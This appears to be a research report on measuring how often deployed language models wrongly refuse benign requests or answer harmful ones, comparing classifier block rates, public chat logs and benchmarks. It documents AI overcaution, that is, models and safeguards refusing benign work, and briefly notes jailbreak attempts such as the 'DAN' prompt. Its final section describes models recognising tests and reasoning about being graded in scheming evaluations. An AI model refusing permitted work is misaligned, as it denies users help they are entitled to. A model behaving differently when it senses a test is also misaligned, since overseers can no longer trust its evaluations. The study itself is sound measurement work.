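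HT World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025), a trade-press article, cites OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users. Of those, 0.15% is 1.2 million people a week and 0.07% is 560,000. The article includes suicidal thoughts in the 0.07%, but OpenAI's figure covers only psychosis and mania. Multiplying these counts by 52 wouldn't give a yearly total, because many people would be counted in more than one week. The counts also cover everyone who may have needed care, and most of them may have received a good reply. Turning the GPT-5.6 forecasts into a yearly number of harmful answers would require the number of turns, not the number of users.

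### Toxicity in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M

Older figures from public collections are far higher. Moderation tools flagged 5.4% of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and about a third of those in the gated version of WildChat.

These rates don't show that the chatbots in the two collections were hundreds of times more dangerous than GPT-5.6, because they count whole conversations instead of turns, combine many kinds of content, and include what the user wrote. A conversation counts as toxic even if the model refuses a vile request. The two collections also attracted people who wanted to test the models' limits. WildChat's rate is higher partly because it used two tools and counted a flag from either one.

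Toxic text is also different from a request the model should have declined. Suppose a woman pastes in threatening messages from her former husband and asks for help summarising them for the police. The conversation is full of abuse, but the model should help. Another user politely asks for an email telling a company's accountant that a supplier has changed its bank details, and mentions that the new account is his own. The email would contain no offensive words, but it would help him steal the supplier's next payment. A toxicity tool is likely to flag the first conversation and miss the second.

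The toxicity rate can therefore be higher or lower than the rate of harmful answers, and no fixed correction converts one into the other. The flags are more useful for stratified sampling.

### From prevalence to under-refusal

Prevalence depends on how often people make harmful requests as well as on how often the model answers them. Let *v* be the prevalence of harmful answers, *b* the share of turns with a harmful request, and *a* the share of harmful answers that were replies to such requests. Then

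under-refusal rate = *av* / *b*

In the million-turn example, *v* was 0.05%, *b* was 0.5% and *a* was 1, which gives the 10% calculated earlier. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI published only *v*. Assuming that every disallowed sexual reply answered a request for such content, the forecast is compatible with very different under-refusal rates:

| Share of turns requesting disallowed sexual content | GPT-5.5 (*v* = 0.05%) | GPT-5.6 Sol (*v* = 0.07%) |
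|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 70% |
| 1% | 5% | 7% |

In the first row, the model usually gives users the disallowed content they ask for, while in the second it nearly always declines. Under the same assumption, the base rate of requests for disallowed sexual content must be at least 0.07% of turns, since a model can't answer more harmful requests than it receives.

The relative change is easier to interpret than either rate. Both simulations used conversations from GPT-5.5's traffic, so both models received roughly the same share of harmful requests. If *a* is also the same for both models, the under-refusal rate rose by 40%, whatever the base rate was. We can't make the same inference from rates measured in two models' separate deployments, because their users may have asked for different things.

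But *a* may have changed too. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol more often answered innocent requests for romantic stories with explicit scenes. If this accounted for all of the additional 20 violations per 100,000 turns, the under-refusal rate wouldn't have changed. The developer would then need to train the model not to add explicit content that users didn't ask for, and making it refuse more requests would only add over-refusals.

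The October 2025 figures can't supply the missing base rate, though they show how often sensitive messages arrive. Dividing GPT-5.5's 0.03% rate of disallowed mental-health replies by the 0.01% of messages with signs of psychosis or mania gives an impossible under-refusal rate of 300%. Adding messages about suicide and emotional reliance raises the denominator to 0.09% and gives 33%. This rate looks plausible but is no better founded, because the numerator and denominator cover different periods and use different definitions. The denominator also counts messages that show distress, which are not harmful requests, since the model should usually answer them with care.

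A developer could narrow the range by having people label a modest random sample of requests. In a sample of 10,000, they would expect to find about 10 requests for disallowed sexual content if the base rate is 0.1%, and about 100 if it is 1%. That difference is large enough to distinguish an under-refusal rate near 70% from one near 7%.

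## How often deployed models refuse benign requests

Most published rates from real traffic include all refusals or safeguard blocks, even the correct ones, so they are at best an upper limit on over-refusal. Anthropic has published block rates for the classifiers around its models. Evidence on refusals by the models themselves comes mainly from outside researchers, who studied older models in public logs.

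### Anthropic's weapons classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a pair of classifiers that check a user's messages and Claude's reply, and stop the exchange if they detect prohibited content. The researchers trained them on examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of what to allow and block. Adding a version that covered chemical weapons to Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the refusal rate on 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai's Free and Pro users by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. Requests for help with chemical weapons are presumably so rare in ordinary traffic that nearly all of these extra refusals were mistakes.

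Anthropic described the increase as not statistically significant, probably because the comparison treated the guarded and unguarded systems as separate samples. If Claude alone refused 1% of conversations, for example, the standard error of the difference between two such samples would be about 0.22 points, and an increase of 0.38 points would fall just short of significance. But a classifier can only add refusals. If both systems handled the same conversations and Claude's own replies were the same each time, the 19 extra refusals would be a statistically significant increase, with a 95% interval of 0.23 to 0.59 points.

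The block rate also depends on the researchers' choices. They set the classifiers' thresholds so that refusals would rise by no more than 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat. Classifiers built the same way but with a different constitution had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic, more than four times as high.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a successor aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A low-compute probe, which reads Claude's internal activity, screened all traffic and passed about 5.5% of it to a classifier that needs more compute. They ran the system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. This was a "shadow deployment", which normally means that the system classifies live traffic without acting on the results.

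Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of this work, gives the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the proportion of all queries refused. If two-fifths of the refused queries did seek help with weapons, the system would have wrongly refused 0.03% of all queries.

Anthropic also describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but the first figure is a share of conversations and the second is a share of queries. If conversations averaged about eight queries and none had more than one block, 0.05% of queries would be about 0.4% of conversations, and there would have been no drop. The classifiers also covered different weapons and guarded different models. Cunningham and colleagues' own results allow a better comparison. The previous design refused 0.073% of production queries, so the new system cut refusals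 by about a third. Two intermediate designs refused fewer queries than the new system, 0.038% and 0.036%.

### Fallbacks from Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the model's safeguards caused a fallback in under 5% of sessions. The model's *System Card* (2026) lists the subjects that trigger its new classifiers: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of frontier AI, and distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs).

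| | Chemical-weapons classifiers | Successor system | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 2025 | January 2026 | June 2026 |
| Rate | 0.38 points | 0.05% | Under 5% |
| Unit | Conversation | Query | Session |
| What counts | Refusals added by the classifiers | All flags | All fallbacks |
| Subjects | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, distillation, frontier AI development |

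The Fable 5 figure looks about a hundred times higher than the successor system's, but much of that gap could arise because the Fable 5 figure counts sessions, and a session counts as a fallback if the classifiers trigger even once. If each request had a 0.1% chance of triggering them, a coding session with 50 requests would have a 4.9% chance of at least one fallback. The Fable 5 classifiers also cover ordinary professional subjects, which come up far more often than questions about nerve agents.

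The 5% includes both correct and mistaken fallbacks. A request for working ransomware counts the same as a student's question about how cells copy their DNA. Because we don't know how many sessions were of each kind, we can say only that mistaken fallbacks affected fewer than 5% of sessions. We also don't know how much a mistaken fallback affects the student, because it usually passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, which may answer it well.

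The figure is probably also out of date. Two days after the launch, Anthropic revised its description of the safeguards on frontier AI development to say that they trigger a fallback, so a count from the first two days may have missed those fallbacks. The figure also predates the August retraining of the biology classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks by 85%. If biology had caused a quarter of all fallbacks, that cut would have lowered the total by about a fifth.

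### Defensive security work and Claude Fable 5.1

To estimate mistaken blocks, Anthropic needed a set of sessions that were known to be benign. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, describes how the company assembled one for cybersecurity:

1. It sampled a mixture of cyber-related traffic from two older models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.
2. A language-model judge picked out the sessions that were purely defensive. Anthropic's examples of defensive work include patching a known vulnerability and responding to a break-in.
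3. Anthropic counted how many of these sessions the newer models' safeguards blocked.

Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer benign requests than Fable 5, but more than Claude Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at cyberattacks, so the extra blocks compared with Opus 5 are at least partly deliberate. This test covers only the safeguards. Anthropic measured over-refusal by the model itself on test prompts.

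The result is much closer to an over-refusal rate than the 5% figure is, because the denominator contains only sessions that the judge labeled benign. But selecting sessions by topic makes the rate far higher than it would be for all traffic. Suppose a million benign sessions include 20,000 that involve defensive security work, and the safeguards block 2,000 of these and 490 of the other 980,000. The block rate is 10% for security work but about 0.25% overall. A security engineer would care more about the 10%. To calculate the overall rate from this figure, an analyst would also need to know what share of sessions involve security work and how often the safeguards block the rest.

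Sampling with a probe can raise the figure further. In a separate test on searches for software vulnerabilities, Anthropic drew the sessions from traffic selected by its monitoring probes. Fable 5.1's safeguards also begin with a probe, and only the traffic it flags reaches the classifier that helps decide whether to block. If the two probes respond to similar features, the sample will contain too many sessions that were at risk of a block. If the monitoring probe selected 5,000 of the 20,000 defensive sessions in the example, including all 2,000 blocked ones, the block rate in the sample would be 40% instead of 10%. If the probes respond to different features, the sample could miss many of the blocks. An analyst could correct for either problem by weighting the sessions, but only if they knew each session's probability of entering the sample.

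On vulnerability searches, Fable 5.1 again blocked less defensive work than Fable 5, and about as much as Opus 5 did at launch. Part of the improvement came from a rule change that lets users look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have. Fable 5.1 still blocks the same search in compiled programs, which Anthropic considers more typical of attackers. Anthropic acknowledges that some people search compiled programs for innocent reasons, but blocking them wouldn't count as a false positive, because it uses that term only for blocks a classifier was not meant to make. The same block would be an over-refusal under a policy that allowed such searches.

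Even a few mistakes by the judge could greatly inflate these block rates. Suppose it labels 1,000 sessions as purely defensive, but 50 of them are really attacks. If the safeguards block all 50 attacks and 20 of the 950 defensive sessions, the apparent rate of mistaken blocks is 7%, but the true rate is 2.1%. This inflation is hard to avoid when the safeguards catch nearly all attacks, as Fable 5.1's did in Anthropic's tests. People could check for it by reading only the blocked sessions, 70 in this example.

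The test also used older traffic, in which the replies came from Opus 4.7 and 4.8. A more capable model might write exploit code or technical detail that triggers a classifier where the older model's reply did not, and customers may bring it harder security problems. Both effects would make Fable 5.1's block rate higher in use than in the test.

### Refusals by models in public logs

Kireyev labelled 558,739 replies by 15 models in 354,127 English conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, refusals made up 21.8% of replies by Llama 2 13B, 8.0% by GPT-4 and 6.3% by Vicuna-33B. In general WildChat traffic, the rates were 5.7% for GPT-4o mini, 4.2% for GPT-4o and 1.9% for GPT-4.1 mini.

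These rates cover refusals for any reason, including a lack of ability. They also include some labelling errors. For example, 11.8% of replies from the original Llama 13B were labelled as refusals, although the model had no safety training. It may have imitated refusals in its training text, or written rambling replies that were hard to classify. When WildGuard was used to label the same model's first replies to risky prompts, the result differed for 24% of replies with a main label of refusal and 28% of those with a main label of answer.

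The choice of judge can change how refusal rates compare between two samples. Kireyev drew one WildChat sample from general traffic and another chosen to include more risky prompts. The table gives refusal rates for the same two models in each sample, counting only first replies to messages that scored above 0.01 for risk.

| | Main label, general sample | Main label, risk-enriched sample | WildGuard, general sample | WildGuard, risk-enriched sample |
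|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.0% | 12.6% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.3% | 4.0% | 4.6% | 4.5% |

GPT-4o mini refused more than three times as often in the general sample as in the other sample according to the main label, but the rates were almost identical according to WildGuard. The main label was based on WildGuard's whenever OpenAI's content filter rejected a conversation. If that happened more often in one sample, it could explain part of the gap. The soft refusals that Kireyev noted in the general sample could explain more of it.

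Kireyev also divided first messages into ten risk bands, using the same cut-offs for every model. In the riskiest band, with scores of at least 0.571, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 refused 11% of prompts. GPT-4 Turbo refused 42% in its November 2023 version and 26% in its January 2024 version. These rates alone do not establish that OpenAI made the model overcautious in late 2023 and then partly corrected this.

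But these rates count all refusals, and the riskiest band presumably contains many requests that a model should decline. Suppose that 40% of the prompts were harmful. A model that refused 42% of all prompts could have refused every harmful request and only 3% of the benign ones, or answered every harmful request and refused 70% of the benign ones. The version that refused 11% would have answered at least 72% of the harmful requests, so its low refusal rate may reflect more under-refusal rather than less over-refusal. The versions also received different prompts, because they served WildChat in different months.

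Pasch's study comes closer to isolating wrongful refusals because it separates ethical refusals from technical ones. It covers 49,938 single-turn comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users send a prompt to two models and vote for the better reply. A classifier labelled 2.7% of the replies as ethical refusals and 3.2% as technical ones. OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag 70% of the prompts that led to ethical refusals. Some of these unflagged prompts asked for light-hearted jokes or ways to cheat in video games.

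Ethical refusals of unflagged prompts therefore made up about 1.9% of all replies. This is only a rough guide to over-refusal. Some unflagged prompts may have been harmful, some flagged ones were probably benign, and the classifier was right only 88% of the time on test data. Most of the models are also several generations old.

### Near-identical prompts with different outcomes

If people react differently to a wrongful refusal than to a justified one, analysts might be able to detect over-refusal from those reactions without labeling the requests. To test this, they first have to separate the effect of the refusal from the effect of the request. In the conversations with Koala-13B, an early open model, users who received a refusal were 21 percentage points less likely to send another message than users who received an answer. But people who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner whatever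 the model replies, and once Kireyev adjusted for the prompts, the gap shrank to 3 points.

Kireyev's method relies on prompts that a model happened to refuse in one conversation and answer in another. For example, one user of GPT-4 Turbo asked for an episode of a series based on Disney's *Encanto* in which Mirabel hypnotises her cousin into behaving like a dog. The identical prompt appears in ten conversations, and the model refused it nine times and answered it once.

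Exact duplicates are too rare to carry the whole analysis, so Kireyev also trained statistical models on each prompt's text and risk score. They predict the chance of a refusal, *e*, and the chance that the user would send another message if the model answered, *m*. With *Y* equal to 1 if the user did send another message and 0 otherwise, the effect of a refusal is

effect = (1/*n*<sub>R</sub>) × [Σ<sub>refused</sub> (*Y* − *m*) − Σ<sub>answered</sub> (*e* / (1 − *e*)) × (*Y* − *m*)]

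where *n*<sub>R</sub> is the number of refused conversations. The sum over refused conversations compares what users did with what they would probably have done after an answer. The sum over answered conversations corrects errors in that prediction, giving more weight to prompts that the model often refuses.

In one of the refused *Encanto* conversations, *m* was 0.293 and the user left, which contributes −0.293 to the total inside the brackets. In the answered conversation, *m* was 0.371 and *e* was 0.497, but that user left too. Its contribution is +0.367, because the prediction had been too optimistic about how often users would stay after an answer. (The two values of *m* differ because Kireyev trained several versions of the models, so that no conversation helped to predict itself.)

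Thirteen of the 19 groups had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven, a refusal made users significantly less likely to send another message:

| Group | Effect of a refusal, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33B | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
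| GPT-4o, general sample | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13B | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o, risk-enriched sample | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |

In the other six groups, the effect was not distinguishable from zero. The intervals for the GPT models account for repeat users. LMSYS-Chat-1M doesn't identify users, so the intervals for the two Vicuna models account only for near-identical prompts. The apparent decline across the three GPT-4 versions, from 17.4 to 9.8 points, could easily be due to chance.

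The estimates assume that nothing outside the prompt's text and risk score affects both the refusal and the user's decision to continue. This is plausible for WildChat, which used the same randomness setting in at least 99.6% of conversations in every group, but LMSYS-Chat-1M let users change that setting and didn't record their choices. In the three largest WildChat groups, 77% to 84% of the matched pairs of near-identical prompts also shared an IP address, so the "refused user" and the "answered user" may often be one person trying again. When Kireyev matched only prompts from different addresses, the estimated effect for the November version of GPT-4 Turbo grew from −11.9 to −27.6 points, although the prompts in those pairs were less alike.

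### Whether users' reactions reveal wrongful refusals

Kireyev's comparison holds the request constant, so it can show that a refusal drove users away, but not whether the request was benign. A patient who gives up after being refused an answer about drug interactions and a fraudster who gives up after being refused a phishing email both count as lost users, although only the first refusal was a mistake.

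The wording of a refusal also affects how people react. For the November version of GPT-4 Turbo, short refusals reduced the rate at which users continued the conversation by 16.6 points, and long ones reduced it by 9.6. A developer could therefore keep more users by writing more considerate refusals, without correcting any of the model's wrong decisions.

Persistence is no better as evidence. A user who rephrases a refused question may have been misunderstood, or may be looking for a way around the rules. Kireyev had a language model classify the next message in conversations that continued:

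| Next message, excluding empty ones | After a refusal | After an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats, rephrases or refines the request | 58.3% | 82.8% |
| Escalates with tactics meant to get around the model's rules | 19.5% | 6.5% |
| Starts a new topic | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Complains without retrying | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Thanks, small talk or other | 4.3% | 1.9% |

After a refusal, users retried or escalated the request in 78% of these messages. The share was also 78% in the GPT-3.5 Turbo group, where a refusal appeared to make users more likely to continue, though not significantly. After an answer, the equivalent share was higher, at 89%, because people refine a request that is going well. A high share of follow-ups on the same request therefore doesn't show that a refusal was wrong.

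Escalation was three times as common after a refusal as after an answer, but many of these users had probably been trying to get around the rules from the start. In one matched pair from the GPT-3.5 Turbo group, the same IP address was used twice to submit a well-known prompt telling ChatGPT to act as "DAN", a character that can "do anything now".

Counting complaints would not give an over-refusal rate, even though they are eight times as common after a refusal, because people may complain about a justified refusal almost as readily as about a wrongful one. If 31% of refusals are wrong, as in the million-turn example, and users complain after 10% of the wrongful refusals and 7% of the correct ones, then 39% of complaints about refusals would follow a wrongful one. Reading the refusals that drew complaints would therefore turn up mistakes slightly faster than reading refusals at random.

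Votes have a similar weakness because they don't show whether the refused request was benign. In Pasch's data, ethical refusals won 8% of their comparisons, technical refusals 16%, and ordinary answers 36%. Against an ordinary answer, an ethical refusal won only 4% of the time. People clearly dislike ethical refusals, but someone who wanted instructions for something illegal would also vote for the model that supplied them.

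If we could identify wrongful refusals from votes, voters should penalise refusals much less when the prompt was clearly harmful. Ethical refusals won 11% of comparisons when OpenAI's tool had flagged the prompt and 7% when it had not. This difference is small, though too large to be chance, and it may have little to do with whether voters thought the refusal was justified. The other model is also more likely to refuse an obviously dangerous prompt, and a refusal is more likely to beat another refusal than an answer. Ties were more common on flagged prompts (45% compared with 38%), which is consistent with this explanation. A fairer test would compare flagged and unflagged prompts only where the other model answered. Longer ethical refusals also won more often, so wording matters too.

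Kireyev's near-identical prompts are more useful for finding mistakes than for interpreting reactions. If a policy requires a particular response to a request, a model that both refuses and answers it must be wrong at least once. In its first replies, the model refused the *Encanto* request nine times and answered it once. A person can judge all ten replies by labeling the request as either benign, which makes the nine refusals over-refusals, or harmful, which makes the one answer an under-refusal.

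In the GPT-3.5 Turbo group, 455 matched pairs had almost identical wording, but the model refused one prompt and answered the other. Labelling those prompts would be an easy way to collect confirmed cases of over-refusal and under-refusal. It would not show how often either occurs, because prompts that people submit repeatedly and that the model treats inconsistently are unlikely to be typical of everything it refuses.

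## How real-traffic rates compare with test-set rates

Models usually make far more mistakes on static test sets than in ordinary conversations. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam failed to comply with 18.5% of the harmless requests in its developers' safety test but refused or redirected only 3.4% of prompts from WildChat. This gap matters more because, in several published comparisons, test scores neither rank models correctly nor rise and fall with the rates in traffic.

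### Building XSTEST and OR-Bench

Röttger and colleagues wrote the *XSTEST* prompts by hand, following rules for making an innocent question look dangerous. Some prompts ask about fictional characters, such as Harry Potter's criminal history. Others ask for definitions ("What is suicide?") or use violent words harmlessly, as in the question about killing a Python process. Cui and colleagues found that these prompts had become too easy, since Meta's Llama 3 70B could answer nearly all of them properly. They built *OR-Bench*, which is much larger and harder, with the help of language models:

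1. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few safety restrictions, wrote 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, such as violence, privacy and deception.
2. The same model rewrote each one as five safer requests. In one of the examples it worked from, a question about breaking into a house becomes a plea from someone who has lost their keys. Its instructions ruled out words like "legal" and "safe", which would have made the prompts too obviously harmless.
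3. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro voted on whether each new prompt was safe. If they rejected a prompt, an unmoderated model answered it, and the prompt could still qualify if the answer turned out to be safe.
4. About 80,000 prompts passed. For a hard subset, the researchers kept prompts that at least three of six leading models had refused, and sampled about 1,000 of them.

The fourth step guarantees high refusal rates on the hard subset, because if at least three of the six models refused each prompt, the six must refuse at least half of the subset on average. Their published rates average 62%. One of them, Claude 3 Opus, refused 91.0% of the hard subset but only 9.0% of the full set. Cui and colleagues say the full set is a better guide to normal use, although every prompt in it began as a harmful request.

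Selecting prompts this way can also change which model looks stricter. Llama 3 70B refused 2.2% of the full set, slightly less than Mistral Medium's 2.6%. On the hard subset, Llama refused 37.7% and Mistral 13.9%. Llama was one of the six models used to choose the hard prompts and Mistral was not, which probably explains part of the reversal. This may not be the full explanation, because the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo was also not among the six, yet its rate rose from 2.4% to 38.4%.

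The definition of a benign prompt also depends on the models that voted. Cui and colleagues tried Claude 3 Opus as a voter but dropped it because it labeled many prompts toxic that the other models labeled safe, and it agreed with Llama 3 70B only 56% of the time. *OR-Bench* therefore measures Claude against a standard set by competitors' models. Two experts who read 1,319 hard prompts mostly agreed with that standard. They flagged 38 as unsafe, and after a second look the researchers considered most of those acceptable too.

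### Current scores

Anthropic tests its models on harmful and benign prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The benign prompts concern sensitive subjects but are appropriate to answer. The table gives results for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, and three earlier models. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.1's successor in November. "API" means the model without a system prompt, and "claude.ai" means the same model with the system prompt used in Anthropic's chat product.

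| | Benign prompts refused, API | Benign prompts refused, claude.ai | Harmless replies to harmful prompts, API | Harmless replies to harmful prompts, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.94% | 99.54% |

On the API, Fable 5.1 gave a harmful reply to 5.33% of the harmful prompts, the worst result of the four models. On claude.ai, it did so for 0.47%, practically tied with Fable 5 for the best result. The system prompt alone changed the models' ranking, so a test score from one configuration may not apply to another company's product built on the same model.

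Measured rates also depend on how replies are graded. Most of Fable 5.1's shortfall against Opus 5 on the API came from prompts about illegal drugs. The model tended to refuse the explicit request but then give related practical details. In one case it declined to name an injection dose but described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic grades conservatively and counted many such replies as failures, even when they discouraged drug use. A harm-reduction charity might have counted some of them as good answers.

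Longer conversations can produce much lower scores on the same subject. Fable 5.1 gave harmless replies to 99.30% of single prompts about suicide and self-harm on the API. When a simulated user pursued the subject over several turns, the model responded appropriately throughout in 60% of conversations (±14 percentage points). On claude.ai the figure was 94%. The longer test uses a different and more demanding standard, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but a developer who tested only single prompts would have missed the problem.

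All of these tests leave out Anthropic's outer safeguards, which block far more on some test sets than in ordinary use. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long, complex jobs, while Anthropic put the share of sessions that triggered the safeguards at under 5%.

The test that Beam's developers use contains 1,500 conversations written by people, 100 in each of 15 harm categories. About half are adversarial, meaning that the user tries to work around the model's safety rules. The writers assigned every request to one of four levels:

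| Level of request | What Beam did |
|---|---|
| Clearly harmless | Complied with 87.7% |
| Grey area, but permissible | Complied with 70.8% |
| Harmful, with ambiguous intent or an innocent-sounding reason | Refused or redirected 83.4% |
| Clearly harmful | Refused or redirected 94.7% |

Overall, Beam complied with 81.5% of harmless requests and refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful ones. Its 18.5% failure rate on harmless requests, compared with Fable 5.1's 0%, doesn't show that Beam is vastly more cautious. Beam's test counts a redirection or an incoherent reply as a failure, and all of its longer conversations contain at least one harmful turn, which may make a model more likely to refuse the harmless ones. The two companies also wrote their own prompts, and nobody has published a common scale for comparing their difficulty.

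An easy set of benign prompts can also hide how much a safety measure increases over-refusal. On *OR-Bench*'s hard prompts, adding a system prompt that asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to be safe as well as helpful made it refuse about 35% more toxic prompts and about 55% more benign ones. Anthropic's system prompt appears to have raised Fable 5.1's over-refusal rate by only a third of a percentage point. Fable 5.1 is a much better model, but some of the difference may come from the benign prompts used in each test, because prompts that no model refuses can't be used to compare how much over-refusal each system prompt causes.

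### When the rankings reverse

Beam's developers also gave their 100,000 WildChat prompts to 12 other open-weight models and classified all the replies with the judge from the safety test. A model's refusal rate on these prompts was a poor guide to how it handled harmful requests. Beam and DeepSeek V4 Flash refused similar shares of the WildChat prompts (2.3% and 2.0%), but Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of the harmful test requests, while DeepSeek averaged only about 46% across the 15 categories. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B refused 4.3% of the WildChat prompts, nearly twice Beam's rate, but refused or redirected fewer of the harmful test requests (about 84%).

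The developers conclude that Beam's caution on their harmless test requests does not extend to benign requests in general. That seems right, although the WildChat result is less precise. The judge matched the majority human label 91.5% of the time. If it mistook 1% of ordinary answers for refusals, those errors would account for over two-fifths of Beam's 2.3% refusal rate on WildChat but would barely affect the 18.5% failure rate on the test requests.

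An older and much smaller check shows a complete reversal. In 2024, a researcher ran five models on 200 English WildChat prompts that the dataset marked as non-toxic and on a sample from *OR-Bench*. One of the models was a version of Llama 3 trained with "circuit breakers", a method that disrupts the model's internal activity when it begins to produce something harmful.

| | WildChat prompts refused | *OR-Bench* prompts refused |
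|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 20% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.5% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3 with circuit breakers | 9% | 38.5% |
| Llama 3 | 5.5% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 2.5% | 1.5% |

Claude 3 Opus refused more than twice as many WildChat prompts as the circuit-breaker model, but less than a quarter as many *OR-Bench* prompts. With 200 prompts, each WildChat rate is uncertain by about four to six percentage points, so the gap between the two is unlikely to be due to chance.

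The researcher then read every WildChat prompt that at least one model had refused, and found that most of the refusals had nothing to do with danger. Claude declined to write fan fiction about copyrighted characters, while GPT-4o wrote it. Claude also asked for clarification on some tasks that GPT-4o attempted without asking, and the judge counted these questions as refusals. The judge also misread some ordinary answers as refusals. The circuit-breaker model, however, did show some over-caution about harm. For example, it refused a request for two websites with free ebooks, while the original Llama 3 suggested Project Gutenberg.

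Both rankings can therefore be correct. Someone who wanted help with fan fiction would have found Claude stricter, and someone asking about shoplifting methods to protect a shop would probably have had more trouble with the circuit breakers. The researcher preferred *OR-Bench* for studying defences like circuit breakers because it concentrates on prompts they are likely to affect. But neither column gives an over-refusal rate for real traffic, because the WildChat column counts copyright refusals, clarifying questions and labelling errors along with safety refusals, and the *OR-Bench* column leaves out nearly everything people ordinarily ask.

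### Whether difficult prompts predict changes in traffic

Although test scores are too high, a developer could still use them to tell whether a new model is safer than the last one. Williams and colleagues tested this with Challenging Prompts, an OpenAI test made up of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. They compared predictions from this test and from replayed traffic with what happened in ChatGPT after three releases. The comparison covers nine categories of disallowed content for each release, or 27 changes in all.

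For the 13 changes in which the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, replayed traffic predicted the direction correctly 12 times (92%) and Challenging Prompts seven times (54%). The replay was right on all seven changes that Challenging Prompts got right, plus five more. If the two methods were equally good and the cases independent, all five disagreements would favor the same method about 6% of the time. For the 14 smaller changes, the replay was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine times, so neither did much better than a coin toss.

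Three of the six wrong predictions from Challenging Prompts were in extremism. Every model had a 0.0% failure rate in that category, so the test predicted no change, while the rate in ChatGPT went from 0.1 per 100,000 turns to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6. Without extremism, the replay was right in nine of ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven of ten. That is a much smaller advantage, but the test's failure to register any change in extremism is still a real defect.

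The results for violent wrongdoing are harder to excuse:

| | Challenging Prompts failed | Violations per 100,000 ChatGPT turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.8% | 35 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.1% | 20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1% | 25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.9% | 16 |

The test-set and real-traffic rates moved in opposite directions at every release, so a developer who relied on the test scores to predict the change in real traffic would have been wrong all three times. GPT-5 did best on the test and worst in traffic. The differences between test scores are small, so some of these changes may be noise.

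OpenAI's choice of prompts may help explain this. OpenAI included prompts that earlier models had failed on, so the set reflects those models' weaknesses. A new model can improve on these prompts while getting worse on others that nobody has collected. It can also fail on the collected prompts while getting better at the much larger number of milder requests in real traffic.

Williams and colleagues also tried to turn the test scores into forecasts of actual rates. For each category, they fitted this relationship to the three earlier models:

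log(traffic rate) = *α* × log(test failure rate) + *β*

The researchers then put GPT-5.4's test score into the fitted relationship to forecast its rates. Replayed traffic gave a better forecast in six of the nine categories, with a *p*-value of 0.047 for the average difference. The researchers do not treat this as confirmation of their hypothesis, because they corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes. The correction made Challenging Prompts look better and raised the *p*-value from 0.006 to 0.047. The forecasts from test scores were also at a disadvantage, because fitting two numbers to three past models leaves very little evidence about whether the relationship holds.

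### Models that recognise a test

Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and production conversations, it almost always recognised the tests. A separate copy of the model read each complete transcript, so the result measures how recognisable the tests were, not whether the model noticed while replying. The copy's reasoning suggests that it relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Most of the production conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

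The model's reasoning gives more direct evidence. In tests designed to reveal scheming or cheating, GPT-5.2's reasoning included a statement that it was probably in an alignment evaluation in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% of production conversations. Reasoning about how someone might be overseeing or grading it appeared in 62% to 76% of those test samples, compared with 0.12% in production. A second monitor flagged such reasoning as affecting the model's decisions more often in these tests than in replayed traffic. For replayed traffic, all three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of the production rates.

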